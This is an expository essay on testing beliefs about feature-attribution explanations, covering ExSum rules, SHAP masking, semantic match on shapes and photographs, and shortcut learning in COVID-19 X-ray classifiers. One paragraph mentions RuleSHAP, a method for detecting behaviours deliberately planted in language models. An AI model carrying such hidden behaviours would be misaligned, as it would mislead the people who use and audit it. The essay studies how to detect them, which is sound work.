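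Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022) proposed *ExSum*, short for "explanation summary", as a way to test beliefs about a model. The user turns a belief into a rule that predicts attributions, and the software compares the predictions with the attributions of all the words in a dataset.

### Coverage, validity and sharpness

A rule specifies which words it applies to and the range in which their attributions should fall. One example, from *Unpacking black-box models* (Zewe, 2022), an MIT news article about the work, is that negation words have negative attributions. This rule applies to words such as "not", "no" and "nothing", and its range is everything below zero. Each occurrence of a word counts separately, because the same word can get different attributions in different sentences.

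Let *a*(*w*) be 1 if the rule applies to word *w* and 0 if it doesn't. Let *b*(*w*) be the range that the rule predicts and *s*(*w*) the word's actual attribution. Three numbers then describe the rule:

coverage = P( *a*(*w*) = 1 )

validity = P( *s*(*w*) lies in *b*(*w*), given that *a*(*w*) = 1 )

sharpness = 1 − the average of μ(*b*(*w*)) over the words with *a*(*w*) = 1

Here μ(*b*) is the share of attributions, across all words in the dataset, that fall in the range *b*. Coverage is the share of words the rule applies to, and validity is how often its predictions for those words are correct. Sharpness is how much the prediction rules out.

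A rule can easily achieve high validity by being vague. If attributions run from −1 to 1, a rule that predicts "between −1 and 1" is always right. But it rules out nothing, so its sharpness is zero and it is not falsifiable in Popper's sense.

Sharpness depends on how many attributions a range contains, not on how wide it is. If 60% of all words scored between −0.05 and 0.05, a rule that predicted this narrow range would have a sharpness of only 40%. For a rule with a single fixed range, 1 minus the sharpness is the validity the same prediction would have across every word in the dataset. The rule's validity is informative about the words it selects only if it exceeds this baseline.

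### The "memorable" example

In one film review, the word "memorable" gets an attribution of 0.479. A reader might infer that strongly positive words score at least that high. Zhou and colleagues tested this rule. It covers 1.6% of words and has a sharpness of 99.8%, but it is right for only 3.1% of the words it covers.

Moving the lower limit from 0.479 to −0.01 makes the rule look much better.

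| Predicted range | Validity | Sharpness | Share of all words in the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.479 to 1 | 3.1% | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| −0.01 to 1 | 90.4% | 28.6% | 71.4% |

The wider rule is right about 90.4% of strongly positive words. However, it predicts only that these words will not push the output noticeably towards "negative". That is already true of 71.4% of all words, so the rule excludes only the attributions seen in the other 28.6%. Reporting the 90.4% without the 28.6% would greatly overstate how well someone understood the model.

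The original belief was partly right. In the last column, strongly positive words reach 0.479 about 15 times as often as words in general (3.1% against 0.2%). They do tend to matter more, though usually much less than "memorable" did in that sentence.

The expectation was most likely wrong, because the person mistook an exceptional score for a typical one. Nothing in the result suggests that the classifier handles positive words incorrectly or that the explanation method misrepresents the classifier. This mistake is easy to make with Shapley values because they split credit between words that have the same effect, as they did between the two watermarks, but give "memorable" all the credit when it is the only positive word.

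### Generalising from a few explanations

Looking at more examples helps less than one might hope. Zhou and colleagues compared their procedure with informal inspection of 1, 10 and 30 examples and found that rules guided by prior belief did badly.

Thirty sentences may contain too few strongly positive words to test a rule well. *On Sensitivity of Deep Learning Based Text Classification Algorithms* (Miyajiwala, Ladkat and colleagues, 2022) gives an average length of 19 tokens (words or punctuation marks) for sentences in SST-2, a standard film-review dataset. Thirty such sentences contain about 570 tokens, and at 1.6% coverage only about nine of those would be strongly positive words. A rule with a true validity of 72% would pass nine independent checks about one time in 20, so a rule that fitted all nine words might still be much less reliable than it looked. Ten sentences would supply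 only about three such words.

People also tend to overestimate what they have learned from explanations. *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI*, a 2021 user study, asked participants how well they could generalise from explanations and then tested them. With Shapley explanations, their confidence exceeded their scores. *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023) tested SHAP and LIME, which removes parts of an input at random and fits a simple linear model to the resulting outputs. It found that confidence in interpreting explanations depended strongly on the number and variety of samples people had seen. Participants got better at predicting the model when the samples included its mistakes and counterfactual cases. An auditor who looks only at correctly classified reviews doesn't see those mistakes.

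*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) asked people to guess a classifier's verdict on a review and then edit the review to make the classifier less confident. None of the explanations they were shown improved their guesses. But when the classifier was BERT, a language model, global explanations, which show which words generally matter to the classifier, did help people lower its confidence.

### Negative words and stop words in film reviews

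The full rule set for film reviews describes SHAP attributions. Two of its results went against expectations.

Negative words had sharper effects on the classifier than positive words. Zhou suggested to Zewe that reviewers may be polite and avoid blunt criticism. If so, a harsh word would be an unusually reliable sign of a bad review, and the model would be right to treat it as one. Anyone with the labelled reviews could check this without the model by counting how often harsh words appear in favourable reviews and words of praise in unfavourable ones.

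The other surprise concerned stop words, very common words such as "the", "of" and "and". Most people would expect them to have almost no effect on sentiment, so the rule predicted attributions between −0.05 and 0.05, but it was right only 64% of the time. Zhou and colleagues interpret this as a grammaticality bias, meaning that the classifier responds to whether a sentence is well formed as well as to its opinion.

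That interpretation places the cause in the model. There is also good evidence against the expectation itself, and some against the explanation method.

#### Was the expectation reasonable?

The belief that stop words carry no information predates sentiment classifiers. *Stop Removing Stopwords* (Dickinson, 2026) traces it to document retrieval in the 1950s, when common words were deleted to make indexes smaller and, supposedly, to help tell documents apart. Researchers later adopted the habit in text classification without checking that it improved accuracy. When Dickinson tested simple linear classifiers on US Supreme Court opinions, removing the words on standard stop-word lists gave lower accuracy than removing none in all twelve tests. Even a list made for the task, built by testing the removal of some 18,500 candidate words one at a time, brought no detectable benefit. These results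 show that deleting stop words doesn't help, but they don't establish that stop words matter.

Miyajiwala and colleagues provide more direct evidence from film reviews. They trained BERT on unprocessed sentences from SST-2 and tested it on cleaned-up ones. Its accuracy was 90.0% when the cleaning left stop words in and 81.8% when it removed them. Part of that drop could have occurred because BERT was not trained on sentences with missing words. But when they trained BERT on sentences without stop words, its accuracy was still only 84.1%, compared with 90.6% with stop words left in. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from the information lost with the stop words.

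How much information stop words carry depends on the task. Removing them in both training and testing left BERT's accuracy at 97.7% for sorting BBC news stories by topic. For sorting questions by type of answer, accuracy fell from 96.2% to 85.6%, presumably because many stop-word lists include "who" and "when". Many also include "not". If the list used here did, part of the loss on film reviews comes from lost negations, and "the" and "of" may matter less than the totals suggest.

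Even so, the expectation that stop words have almost no effect looks too strong for film reviews. The evidence for this doesn't rely on any attribution method, so a flaw in SHAP could not have produced it. But it doesn't show how many of the 36% of stop words outside the range are there because the expectation was too strong.

#### What happens when SHAP hides a word

SHAP's text tool hides a word by replacing it with a mask token, a placeholder symbol, if the model's vocabulary has one. According to the SHAP documentation, the tool can also collapse a run of hidden words into a single mask, and it returns one masked version without averaging over alternatives. The classifier therefore receives sentences with many words missing, unlike the reviews it was trained on.

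Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, illustrate the problem with a version of BERT trained to label single words as positive or negative. Hiding the word leaves only the mask, which never appeared in that training, so the output for the mask depends largely on the network's initial weights and training settings. Yet that output is the baseline for every word's attribution. Two classifiers that learned the same things from the data could therefore give "the" different scores because their random initial weights differed.

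The way SHAP shares credit can also raise the score of a stop word. Its partition explainer groups features into a hierarchy and, as SHAP's *Partition explainer* documentation notes, often assigns credit to a group when the number of model runs is limited. In text, a group is a stretch of neighbouring words, so in "the brilliant", "the" could receive part of the credit for "brilliant".

Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, measured whether attribution methods favour certain words even when no word predicts the label. They trained two versions of BERT on random strings with random labels, then recorded which token each method ranked first. Without bias, each type of token should come first equally often. They scored bias on a scale from 0 (none) to 1. For strings made up of "table", "the" and full stops, Partition SHAP scored 0.09 with the older BERT and 0.03 with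 the newer one. For strings of assorted punctuation marks, it scored 0.19 and 0.22. The measure combines bias in the model with bias in the method, but the low scores on the first kind of string are some evidence that Partition SHAP isn't strongly biased towards "the" over a noun in general. They don't rule out that a word is ranked too high because it is next to an important one, since random strings have no important words.

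#### Separating the model from the method

The grammaticality interpretation and the masking problem are closely related. SHAP breaks sentences to explain them, so if the classifier reacts to broken sentences, the attributions will reflect that reaction even if it plays little part in classifying ordinary reviews.

Language models are sensitive to grammar. *On the Robustness of Language Encoders against Grammatical Errors* (2020) introduced simulated grammatical errors into several language tasks and measured how often the errors made a model fail. The average failure rate was 26% for BERT and 20% for RoBERTa, a later model in the same family and the most robust of the four tested. The tasks did not include film reviews. If a sentiment classifier is similarly sensitive to errors in real reviews, it might score praise in clumsy English differently from the same praise in polished English,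 which many people would consider a fault.

An auditor could test for this directly by adding ordinary grammatical mistakes to reviews without changing the opinion. To test for the effect of masking, the auditor could follow Hase and colleagues and train the classifier on masked sentences as well as whole ones, so that masked sentences resemble its training data. In their experiments, this lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets. If far more stop words then fell within ±0.05, masking would be the likely cause. But the retrained classifier is a different model, so the result would be only indirect evidence about the original.

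Another option is to replace the hidden word with one that keeps the sentence fluent. In *LIME-LLM*, Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) use a large language model to do this. They report that, compared with those of LIME and Partition SHAP, their attributions agree better with human judgements of which words matter, including on 50 sentences from SST-2. But agreement with human judgements can't settle whether a classifier relies on stop words. People seldom mark "the" as a reason for calling a review positive, so a method that gives "the" a high attribution scores worse even when the classifier does rely on it.

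The evidence so far supports blaming the expectation for part of the mismatch, and it leaves the rest open between the model and SHAP.

### Matching and non-matching words in question pairs

The second study in *ExSum* examines a paraphrase classifier, which decides whether two questions have the same meaning. The question pairs come from QQP, a dataset drawn from the website Quora. A word's meaning matters less here than whether it has a counterpart in the other question, so the rules distinguish matching from non-matching words. One would expect matching words to push the output towards "paraphrase" and non-matching words to push it away.

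In the invented pair "How do I learn French?" and "How can I learn French?", the word "French" matches, so one would expect both copies to have positive attributions. But hiding one copy also leaves the other without a match, so the attribution of a matching word combines the benefit of having the match with the damage done by breaking it.

Suppose the classifier returns 0.8 with both copies of "French" visible, 0.2 with only one and 0.5 with neither. Occlusion gives each copy 0.6, because hiding either one lowers the output from 0.8 to 0.2. The Shapley value averages the effect of adding a copy first, which lowers the output by 0.3, and adding it second, which raises the output by 0.6, so each copy gets 0.15. A rule that matching words must score at least 0.3 would pass with occlusion and fail with Shapley values, although the model is the same.

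When a rule about matching words fails by a modest amount, the range is the first thing to question, because the user may have chosen it with a different kind of attribution in mind. A clearly negative score for a matching word is more interesting, because it could mean that the classifier has learned something odd or that the user's definition of a match is too crude. For example, every word in "Is Python faster than Java?" has a match in "Is Java faster than Python?", yet the questions mean different things. A belief about word order doesn't fit easily into rules for single words, and hypotheses about whole sentences or objects in images need other kinds of test.

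### The cost of writing rules, and attempts to automate it

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their method is laborious. A rule set took about three hours to write, and someone had to create the word features by hand, such as labels for strongly positive words. If those labels are poor, a rule can fail because it covers the wrong words.

The ExSum software automates part of the work. The user can set a target, such as a validity of at least 90%, and the program searches for a range limit that meets it. It can also rescore the rule set without a given rule to show what that rule contributes. But the user still has to write the rules. Zhou told Zewe that AI could speed this up, but that people must stay involved because they have to understand the result.

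When a program automatically chooses a range to reach 90% validity, reaching 90% does not show that the rule predicted the attributions successfully. The informative number is then the remaining sharpness, and a fair test needs sentences that were not used in the tuning.

Later systems generate rules automatically. *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?* (Sovrano, 2025) introduced RuleSHAP, which uses SHAP scores to guide an algorithm towards rules that describe when a language model behaves in a certain way, such as oversimplifying controversial topics. In tests with behaviours Sovrano had planted, its top-ranked rule was correct 57% of the time, against 31% for RuleFit, an older method. Accuracy fell as the planted rules became more complex. Unlike ExSum's rules, which predict the model's attributions, RuleSHAP's predict its outputs.

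Another system, GloVE, groups and summarises local explanations into general rules that describe how a language model judges texts, then verifies the rules. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (2025) reports a user study in which people found the explanations significantly more useful than a baseline, but their understanding of the judge improved only marginally. The rules were highly faithful, but participants struggled to understand them.

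A rule that a program finds describes the model but, unlike one that a person writes in advance, doesn't record what anyone expected. An auditor who wants to test their own view of a classifier still has to write that view down before seeing the program's list.

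## Image and question-answering models: testing hypotheses about larger features

Rules about single words work because a word such as "not" has a meaning of its own, but a single pixel does not. Only a pattern across many pixels forms a recognizable feature, such as a dog's snout or an organ. When a heatmap highlights some of the pixels, the viewer decides what pattern they form.

*Fixing confirmation bias in feature attribution methods via semantic match* (Cinà, Fernández-Llaneza and colleagues, 2023) describes how this can mislead people. A clinician uses a model that diagnoses metabolic disorders from medical images, and several heatmaps highlight build-ups of fat in the liver. The clinician knows that fatty liver is a metabolic condition and may assume the model has learned to detect it. But as with the 20-year-old's teeth, the heatmaps don't show what about those patches affects the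 model's diagnosis.

*Semantic match* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper from the same group, borrows an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. A heatmap for the class "Siberian husky" highlights a dog's snout and paw, which seems sensible. The heatmap for "transverse flute", made from the same photograph, looks almost identical. Someone who saw only the first would probably conclude that the model has learned what a husky's face looks like.

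The same paper contrasts images with health records. A systolic blood pressure of 180 is meaningful regardless of the other columns. If a model attributes a patient's risk to it, a doctor knows what the attribution refers to and can dispute it, perhaps because a drug the patient is taking explains the reading. But tables can also contain larger features. A stage of kidney damage may show up only as a combination of two laboratory values, and separate attributions for the two values don't identify the combination. The problem therefore arises whenever a hypothesis concerns a pattern of features, as nearly all hypotheses about images do.

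### From an impression to a score

Semantic match is agreement between an explanation and a person's reading of it. Suppose a heatmap for a picture of a dog seems to highlight the tail. For that reading to match, other pictures with similar explanations must also have highlighted tails, and pictures in which the model relies on a tail must produce similar explanations. If similar heatmaps also appear for pictures with no tail, the reading is inaccurate.

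Cinà and colleagues write a hypothesis as "if A, then B". Condition A states which cases the hypothesis covers, and condition B states what the explanation should look like in those cases. Their example is a model that sorts road scenes into safe and dangerous. A might be that the picture contains both a pedestrian and a zebra crossing, and B that at least 80% of the attribution falls inside a box around the crossing. The box makes the larger feature testable because it groups thousands of pixels into a single feature.

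One could then count how often B holds when A does, which *ExSum* calls validity. The drawback is the sharp cut-off. Suppose two models both have a validity of 60%, but in the other 40% of cases the first puts 75% of its attribution on the crossing and the second puts 5%. The first comes much closer to the hypothesis, although their validity is the same.

The proposed remedy is to measure distances between explanations. An auditor picks a reference case that satisfies the hypothesis and a distance measure that suits the hypothesis. For road scenes, the distance could be the difference between two explanations' shares of attribution on the crossing, so shares of 90% and 70% would be 0.2 apart.

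The median distance from the reference to the other explanations measures coherence. A small median means that at least half of those explanations resemble the reference.

The AUC (area under the curve) measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen case that satisfies the hypothesis is closer to the reference than a randomly chosen case that doesn't. A value of 1 means that distance separates the two groups perfectly, and 0.5 means that it does no better than chance.

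Since both numbers depend on the reference, Cinà and colleagues repeat the calculation with different references and report the spread.

### A table with a built-in interaction

Their first experiment uses an artificial table with three columns. The columns *x*₁ and *x*₂ hold numbers from a bell curve, and *x*₃ is either 0 or 1. The correct answer is "yes" when

*x*₁*x*₃ − (1 − *x*₃)*x*₁ + *x*₂

is above zero. With *x*₃ = 1 this reduces to *x*₁ + *x*₂, and with *x*₃ = 0 to −*x*₁ + *x*₂. In other words, *x*₃ flips the effect of *x*₁. That interaction is the larger feature here, because no single column contains it.

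A random forest, which combines many decision trees, learned the task perfectly, and the researchers explained it with SHAP. They hypothesized that when *x*₁ is negative and *x*₃ is 0 (condition A), *x*₁ gets a positive attribution (condition B). They first compared explanations by the straight-line distance between them, using all three SHAP values. The AUC was 0.99, but the median distance was 0.20, and a histogram showed a group of explanations far from the reference.

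Much of the original distance came from *x*₂, whose attribution changes from row to row and which the hypothesis doesn't involve. Leaving *x*₂ out of the distance lowered the median to 0.09 and the AUC to 0.92. Some of the drop in the median is due to removing a column, which can never increase a straight-line distance, but the median fell by more than half. The definition of the distance can evidently change the verdict on coherence a good deal, even when the model stays the same.

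The hypothesis also covers only half of the interaction. A model that ignored *x*₃ and always computed −*x*₁ + *x*₂ would also give a negative *x*₁ a positive attribution, so it would pass. Adding the rows with *x*₃ = 1, where a negative *x*₁ should get a negative attribution, would distinguish that model from one that uses *x*₃. The omission matters little here, because a model that ignored *x*₃ could not have learned the task perfectly, but it could matter a lot for a real model, whose correct workings nobody knows.

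### Is the red square big?

The second experiment produced the paper's most dramatic conclusion. It uses MALeViC, a set of computer-drawn scenes that Pezzelle and Fernández (2019), in *Is the Red Square Big?*, built to study words such as "big", whose meaning depends on context. Each scene shows a handful of coloured shapes on a black background. A shape counts as big if its area exceeds a threshold

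*T* = Max − *k*(Max − Min),

where Max and Min are the areas of the largest and smallest shapes in the scene. The value of *k* averages 0.29 and varies a little from scene to scene, because people don't agree exactly on what is big. With *k* at 0.29, in a scene whose areas run from 30 to 80, the threshold is 65.5 and a shape of area 70 is big. If the largest shape has area 120 instead, the threshold rises to 93.9 and the same shape is small.

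Cinà and colleagues selected scenes with only squares and rectangles and exactly one red shape, and trained a neural network to classify the red shape as big or small. It classified 91.5% of 200 test scenes correctly. Varying *k* limits the accuracy possible on this kind of task. Pezzelle and Fernández calculate that a perfect rule with *k* fixed at 0.29 would score about 97% on their main versions. The network therefore did well, and in the first version of their paper, from July 2023, Cinà and colleagues wrote that some heatmaps suggested it had learned which shapes to consider.

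The measurements suggested otherwise. The researchers added up the absolute SHAP values inside a box around the red shape and divided by the total for the scene to get the shape's share. They then tested four hypotheses, which combined a share of at least 10% or below 5% with conditions on whether the prediction was correct. The median distances from the references were around 6 percentage points, including for references with a share below 5%, and the researchers concluded that the red shape's contribution is limited in every scene. However, a median distance of 6 points from a reference below 5% shows only that at least half of the scenes have a share below 11%.

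The network might have relied on the shapes that set the threshold, so the next four hypotheses concerned the combined share of the red, largest and smallest shapes, with cut-offs at 30% and 15%. That share tended to be less than half. Only these three shapes determine the correct answer, so the July 2023 version says the result "strongly suggests" that the network uses a spurious correlation, or shortcut, and the February 2024 version says the results "prove" it.

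#### What the AUC can't show

All eight hypotheses got a high AUC, including ones that contradict each other. This can happen because the labels depend on which scenes satisfy the hypothesis being tested. For example, the red shape's share of attribution in six scenes might be 2%, 4%, 7%, 9%, 12% and 14%. If the scene with 12% is the reference for the hypothesis "at least 10%", the two scenes that satisfy the hypothesis are 0 and 2 points away, and the others are 3 to 10 points away, so the AUC is 1. The distances are the same for "below 5%" if the scene with 4% is the reference. Both hypotheses therefore get an AUC of 1, even though each is true of only a third of the scenes.

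The AUC is high in both cases because the label and the distance that predicts it both come from the share of attribution. Shares drawn at random would also give a high AUC with a cut-off near either end of their range. A high AUC therefore shows that the cases on one side of a cut-off are easy to separate from the rest, but not how many there are. Validity would have distinguished the hypotheses, since "at least 10%" and "below 5%" can't both be true of most scenes.

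#### How much attribution should the shapes get?

The case for a shortcut therefore rests on the low shares, which have to be judged against a baseline. The simplest baseline is area. If attribution were spread evenly over a scene, a shape that covered 3% of it would get 3%. The paper gives no such baseline. Pezzelle and Fernández use scenes 1,478 pixels square and label the possible areas of shapes 30 to 120 without stating the unit. If the unit were a thousand pixels, a red shape would cover between 1.8% and 5% of the scene, and three shapes with areas of 120, 70 and 30 would together cover about 10%. A combined share of 30% would then be three times what their area predicts, which would not suggest that the network ignores them.

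Adding up absolute values also favours the background. Suppose the three shapes cover 10% of the pixels, and the average background pixel has an attribution 15% as large as the average pixel in the shapes. The shapes then get 43% of the total. If the background values are mostly noise, positive and negative errors would roughly cancel in an ordinary sum, but they add up in a sum of absolute values.

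The expectation itself has a further problem: the target, largest and smallest shapes determine the correct answer, but they need not get all the attribution. In a scene with a red target of area 70 and three other shapes of areas 120, 110 and 30, the red shape is small by the rule. If the largest shape is removed, the red one is still small, because the shape of area 110 now sets the threshold, at 86.8. If both large shapes are removed, the red one becomes big. When the red and smallest shapes stay visible throughout, the Shapley value splits the credit equally between the two large ones, as it did between the two watermarks. Even for a network that followed the rule perfectly, half of that credit would therefore go to the shape of area 110, which is neither the target nor the largest nor the smallest.

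Cinà and colleagues concede part of this. They state that their procedure assumes that explanations are faithful to some degree, and that if explanations misrepresent a model, a semantic match is not reliable information about it. They also note that they tried only SHAP and that results can depend on how one specifies the hypothesis. These warnings are fair, but they are hard to reconcile with the word "prove". Even perfect faithfulness would not remove the problem of the second-largest shape, which arises with exact Shapley values.

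#### Changing the scenes instead

An intervention could easily settle the matter, since a computer draws the scenes. One could enlarge the largest shape from 80 to 120, change nothing else, and see whether the network's answer for a red shape of area 70 flips from "big" to "small". One could also move or recolour the shapes that shouldn't affect the answer. If the network relies on a shortcut, some of these moves or recolourings should change its answers, and those that do would help identify the shortcut, which the paper doesn't name.

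Pezzelle and Fernández had already run similar tests on other networks, which read a sentence about a shape along with the scene. They worried that the networks might use a cruder rule and treat "big" as "biggest". So they made a test set with no questions about the biggest or smallest shape, on which the cruder rule would do no better than chance. Two networks that had scored about 94% still scored about 87%, so the shortcut hypothesis failed. Much of the drop probably reflects harder questions, as the ceiling also fell, from 97% to 92%.

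It survived in a harder task, in which a network must compare a rectangle only with the other rectangles in the scene. One network's score fell from 78% to 48%, slightly below chance, so its ordinary score had come from some shortcut. The other's fell from 88% to 65%. Pezzelle and Fernández drew maps of where this second network found its features in two difficult scenes. The maps highlighted the relevant shapes and some irrelevant ones, much as the SHAP values did in the later study, and Pezzelle and Fernández declined to draw conclusions from them.

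### Photographs of vehicles

For a more realistic test, Cinà and colleagues trained a network to detect whether a photograph contains a vehicle. The photographs came from VOC2006, a public collection of 5,307 images with hand-drawn boxes around vehicles, animals and people. The network was right 87.6% of the time.

The median distance was about 0.45 both when the reference had at least 90% of its attribution inside the boxes and when it had less than 10% there. A typical photograph must therefore have around half of its attribution on the boxed objects. The paper concludes that the network focuses substantially on the objects, as one would want.

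The missing baseline matters even more here. A car or a cow can fill half of a photograph, while a shape in MALeViC takes up a small part of its scene. If boxes cover half of the typical photograph, a heatmap of pure noise would have half of its attribution inside them. Object size could then explain much of the contrast between a shapes model that behaves badly and a vehicle model that behaves well. Dividing each share of attribution by the share of the image inside the boxes would be enough to check this.

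### Two question-answering models with a known difference

The last experiment is the most convincing because the researchers knew beforehand what one of the models should have learned. They trained two copies of BERT on SQuAD, a collection of questions about short passages that contain the answers. One copy saw only examples whose answer was in the first sentence, and the other saw about as many examples with answers spread across sentences. The first copy should have learned to rely on the first sentence regardless of where the answer was.

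The first copy's behaviour confirmed this without attributions. It did well on questions whose answer was in the first sentence but poorly on the standard mixture, while the second copy performed about equally on both.

The researchers then added up the attributions in each sentence, excluding the question. The biased model usually had about half or more of its attribution on the first sentence, while the unbiased model most often had 10% to 20%. As a check, they also compared the models on correct predictions where the answer was in the first sentence, since both models should rely heavily on that sentence in these cases. The results were similar, so the earlier difference isn't just a general tendency of one model to produce larger attributions at the start of a passage.

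This experiment avoids the problem of area because both models receive the same passages, so a long first sentence is equally long for both. The shapes model had no second model to compare it with. Training another network on scenes with a deliberate shortcut, and comparing its shares with those of the first, would have made the low figures much easier to interpret.

The AUC is more useful here too, because its dips show the typical share for each model. For the biased model, the AUC dips when the cut-off is at 50%, because many cases lie just on either side of that value and are hard to tell apart. For the unbiased model, it dips at 10%. A histogram of the shares shows these typical values more directly.

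The researchers report that about a tenth of the validation questions are missing from these results because a bug in the SHAP library sometimes made it stop with an error when a question contained a proper name. This is a small fault in the test set-up, and it probably doesn't explain a difference this large.

### Shared Interest

Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2021), in *Shared Interest*, take a more direct route to the same kind of comparison. They reduce the heatmap to a set *S* of highlighted features and compare it with a set *G* that people have marked as relevant. Three scores describe the overlap:

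IoU = |*G* ∩ *S*| / |*G* ∪ *S*|

ground truth coverage = |*G* ∩ *S*| / |*G*|

saliency coverage = |*G* ∩ *S*| / |*S*|

IoU stands for "intersection over union". If people mark 100 pixels, the heatmap highlights 50, and 40 are in both sets, the IoU is 40/110, or 0.36. Ground truth coverage is 0.4, because the heatmap highlights 40 of the 100 marked pixels. Saliency coverage is 0.8, because 40 of the 50 highlighted pixels are inside the marked region. The share of attribution that Cinà and colleagues use is similar to saliency coverage but gives more weight to pixels with larger attributions.

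Combining the scores with whether the prediction was correct gives eight patterns. The examples are from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

| Highlighted features | Correct prediction | Wrong prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the marked region (high IoU) | Human aligned: nearly all of a trailer truck | Confuser: a "moped" that the model calls a "motor scooter" |
| Only part of the marked region (high saliency coverage, low ground truth coverage) | Sufficient subset: a tractor's tyre | Insufficient subset: two dogs' faces in a picture labelled "shopping cart" |
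| Mostly outside it (low IoU) | Sufficient context: a helmet, for "snowmobile" | Distractor: a church behind a moped |
| The marked region and its surroundings (high ground truth coverage, low saliency coverage) | Context dependent: a streetcar and its tracks | Context confusion: a truck beside a field, which the model calls a "harvester" |

An auditor can sort thousands of images this way instead of browsing heatmaps and remembering the striking ones. The table also shows that a mismatch alone doesn't prove the model is at fault. In the moped example, the label is arguably wrong, and in the streetcar example, tracks are a reasonable clue. The snowmobile example is more worrying because a helmet is a poor substitute for the vehicle itself.

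Boggust and colleagues tried the method with a dermatologist evaluating a model for detecting melanoma. In some correctly classified images, the highlighted area extended beyond the mole into the surrounding skin. The dermatologist didn't count this against the model, because cancerous cells can spread past the visible border, and wondered whether the model was detecting changes too subtle for doctors to see. Other images had highlights on unrelated skin or on artefacts that occurred only in benign cases. There were enough of these for the dermatologist to say, "I would discard the model." Overlap scores identified both groups of images, but distinguishing a possible discovery from a shortcut required medical knowledge.

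A second user, a researcher who had helped develop an explanation method, examined beer reviews in which people had marked the sentences about appearance. The researcher had previously skimmed the same reviews in an unsorted file. Grouping them by pattern revealed that a model predicted a good appearance score from the word "beautiful" alone. It also revealed some reviews that people had marked incompletely or incorrectly, which the researcher had never noticed. In those reviews, the human marking caused the mismatch.

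These scores also need a baseline. A heatmap with randomly placed highlights would have an expected saliency coverage equal to the fraction of the picture that people had marked. For LIME, Boggust and colleagues highlight the five regions with the largest positive effects, even if those effects are small. They acknowledge that unfaithful heatmaps would distort the results, and that people don't always rely on exactly the marked object. People can recognise a dog from its face alone, but may need to see the ice rink to know that a black disc is a hockey puck.

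### Overlap as a standard for models

A high overlap score doesn't necessarily mean that the model or the explanation method is good. A correct explanation scores low if the model relies on something people wouldn't mark, as with stop words in film reviews. *ExSum* makes the same point in its appendix, but adds that, between two equally correct methods, the one that agrees more with people may be preferable because it is easier to understand.

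A model can also give a good answer despite a low score. *GLIMPSE* (2025), which explains models that answer questions about images, describes correct answers for which the heatmap and human attention diverged. In one, the heatmap highlighted the surface and lines of a sports court, while people had looked at the players. The model's answer was still reasonable because court lines are good evidence of which sport is being played.

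*To what extent do human explanations of model behavior align with actual model behavior?* (2020) compared eight language models on deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and measured how well the words in people's explanations matched each model's attributions. A model's accuracy did not predict how well it matched. The smaller version of BERT matched best, and larger versions tended to match less well than smaller ones.

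Some researchers use the comparison as a training target. *From Attribution to Action* (2025) reviews methods that use regions marked by people to guide a model's focus during training, including one that combines the marks of several annotators. *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth* (2023) fine-tunes a model so that its explanations fall inside the marked region, or outside it, and adds a second term to the training objective to control changes in performance. Such training may be a sensible way to discourage shortcuts, but it may change the heatmap more than the reasons for the answer. Once training has rewarded overlap, a high score on the same measure is therefore no longer an independent test of whether the model relies on the right things.

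In *Machine Reading, Fast and Slow*, Ray Choudhury, Rogers and Augenstein (2022) required five question-answering models to pass two tests on questions such as which of two films came out earlier. First, the words a model was expected to use, such as the film titles, had to get significantly higher attributions on average than words that should be irrelevant, such as "northern China" in one film's description. Second, the model had to answer correctly both before and after the researchers replaced "earlier" with "later", which reverses the right answer. A model that always picked the same film would fail the second test even if its attributions looked sensible.

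The larger models were more likely to rely on the expected information for comparison questions, but not for questions that required working out whom a pronoun refers to. Even the larger models had trouble generalising, and Ray Choudhury and colleagues concluded that these had probably learned particular word patterns instead of the general idea of comparison. The researchers also allowed for a model relying on something no reader had thought of, provided that a competent person would accept it as relevant afterwards. For example, they would accept a health model that had discovered an unknown interaction between drugs, but not one whose predictions followed the release dates of Marvel films.

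## COVID-19 X-ray classifiers: a mismatch caused by a faulty model

The network that judged red shapes was only suspected of using a shortcut, because no intervention had confirmed what its heatmaps suggested. An earlier study of chest X-rays completed its test. In 2020, several research groups published neural networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays almost without error. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, tested and refuted the natural expectation that these networks had learned what the disease does to the lungs, typically a hazy whitening on both sides.

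### Where the X-rays came from

The first reason to doubt the classifiers was their training data. Few X-rays of such a new disease were available, and many developers took their positive images from one source and their negative images from another. Any consistent difference between the sources, such as the style of lettering, then predicts the diagnosis perfectly during training. Researchers call this worst-case confounding. Janizek told the University of Washington's computer science school (Allen School, 2021) that it lets a system "just learn to recognize datasets".

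DeGrave's (2024) dissertation, *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, includes the study and its supplementary tests and describes the two main datasets. The mixed dataset imitates those that developers had used, combining 112,120 negative X-rays from one US hospital with 408 X-rays from scientific papers and websites, 312 of them positive. The Valencia dataset has fewer obvious shortcuts because all its images come from one region of Spain. It contains 96,270 negative X-rays from a single hospital and 1,596 positive ones taken at several hospitals in a different period.

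The researchers trained ten kinds of model, including three that other groups had designed for COVID-19. They used DenseNet-121, a standard image network, for most of the detailed tests.

### Scores at other hospitals

COVID-19 should look much the same in any hospital, so a classifier that recognises it should work on X-rays from elsewhere. The researchers measured performance with the AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive X-ray above a random negative one. DenseNet-121 trained on the mixed dataset had an AUC of 0.992 on new images from the same sources but 0.76 on the Valencia images. When it was trained on the Valencia dataset, its AUC fell from 0.995 on Valencia images to 0.70 on the mixed images. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the classifiers lost about half of their advantage over chance. The other nine kinds of model also did much worse on outside images.

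*The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions* (2021), by a separate group, found the same problem in three published COVID-19 models. All three had AUCs above 0.93 on images from their usual source, but their performance dropped steeply on outside data, including X-rays from a hospital trust in Leeds.

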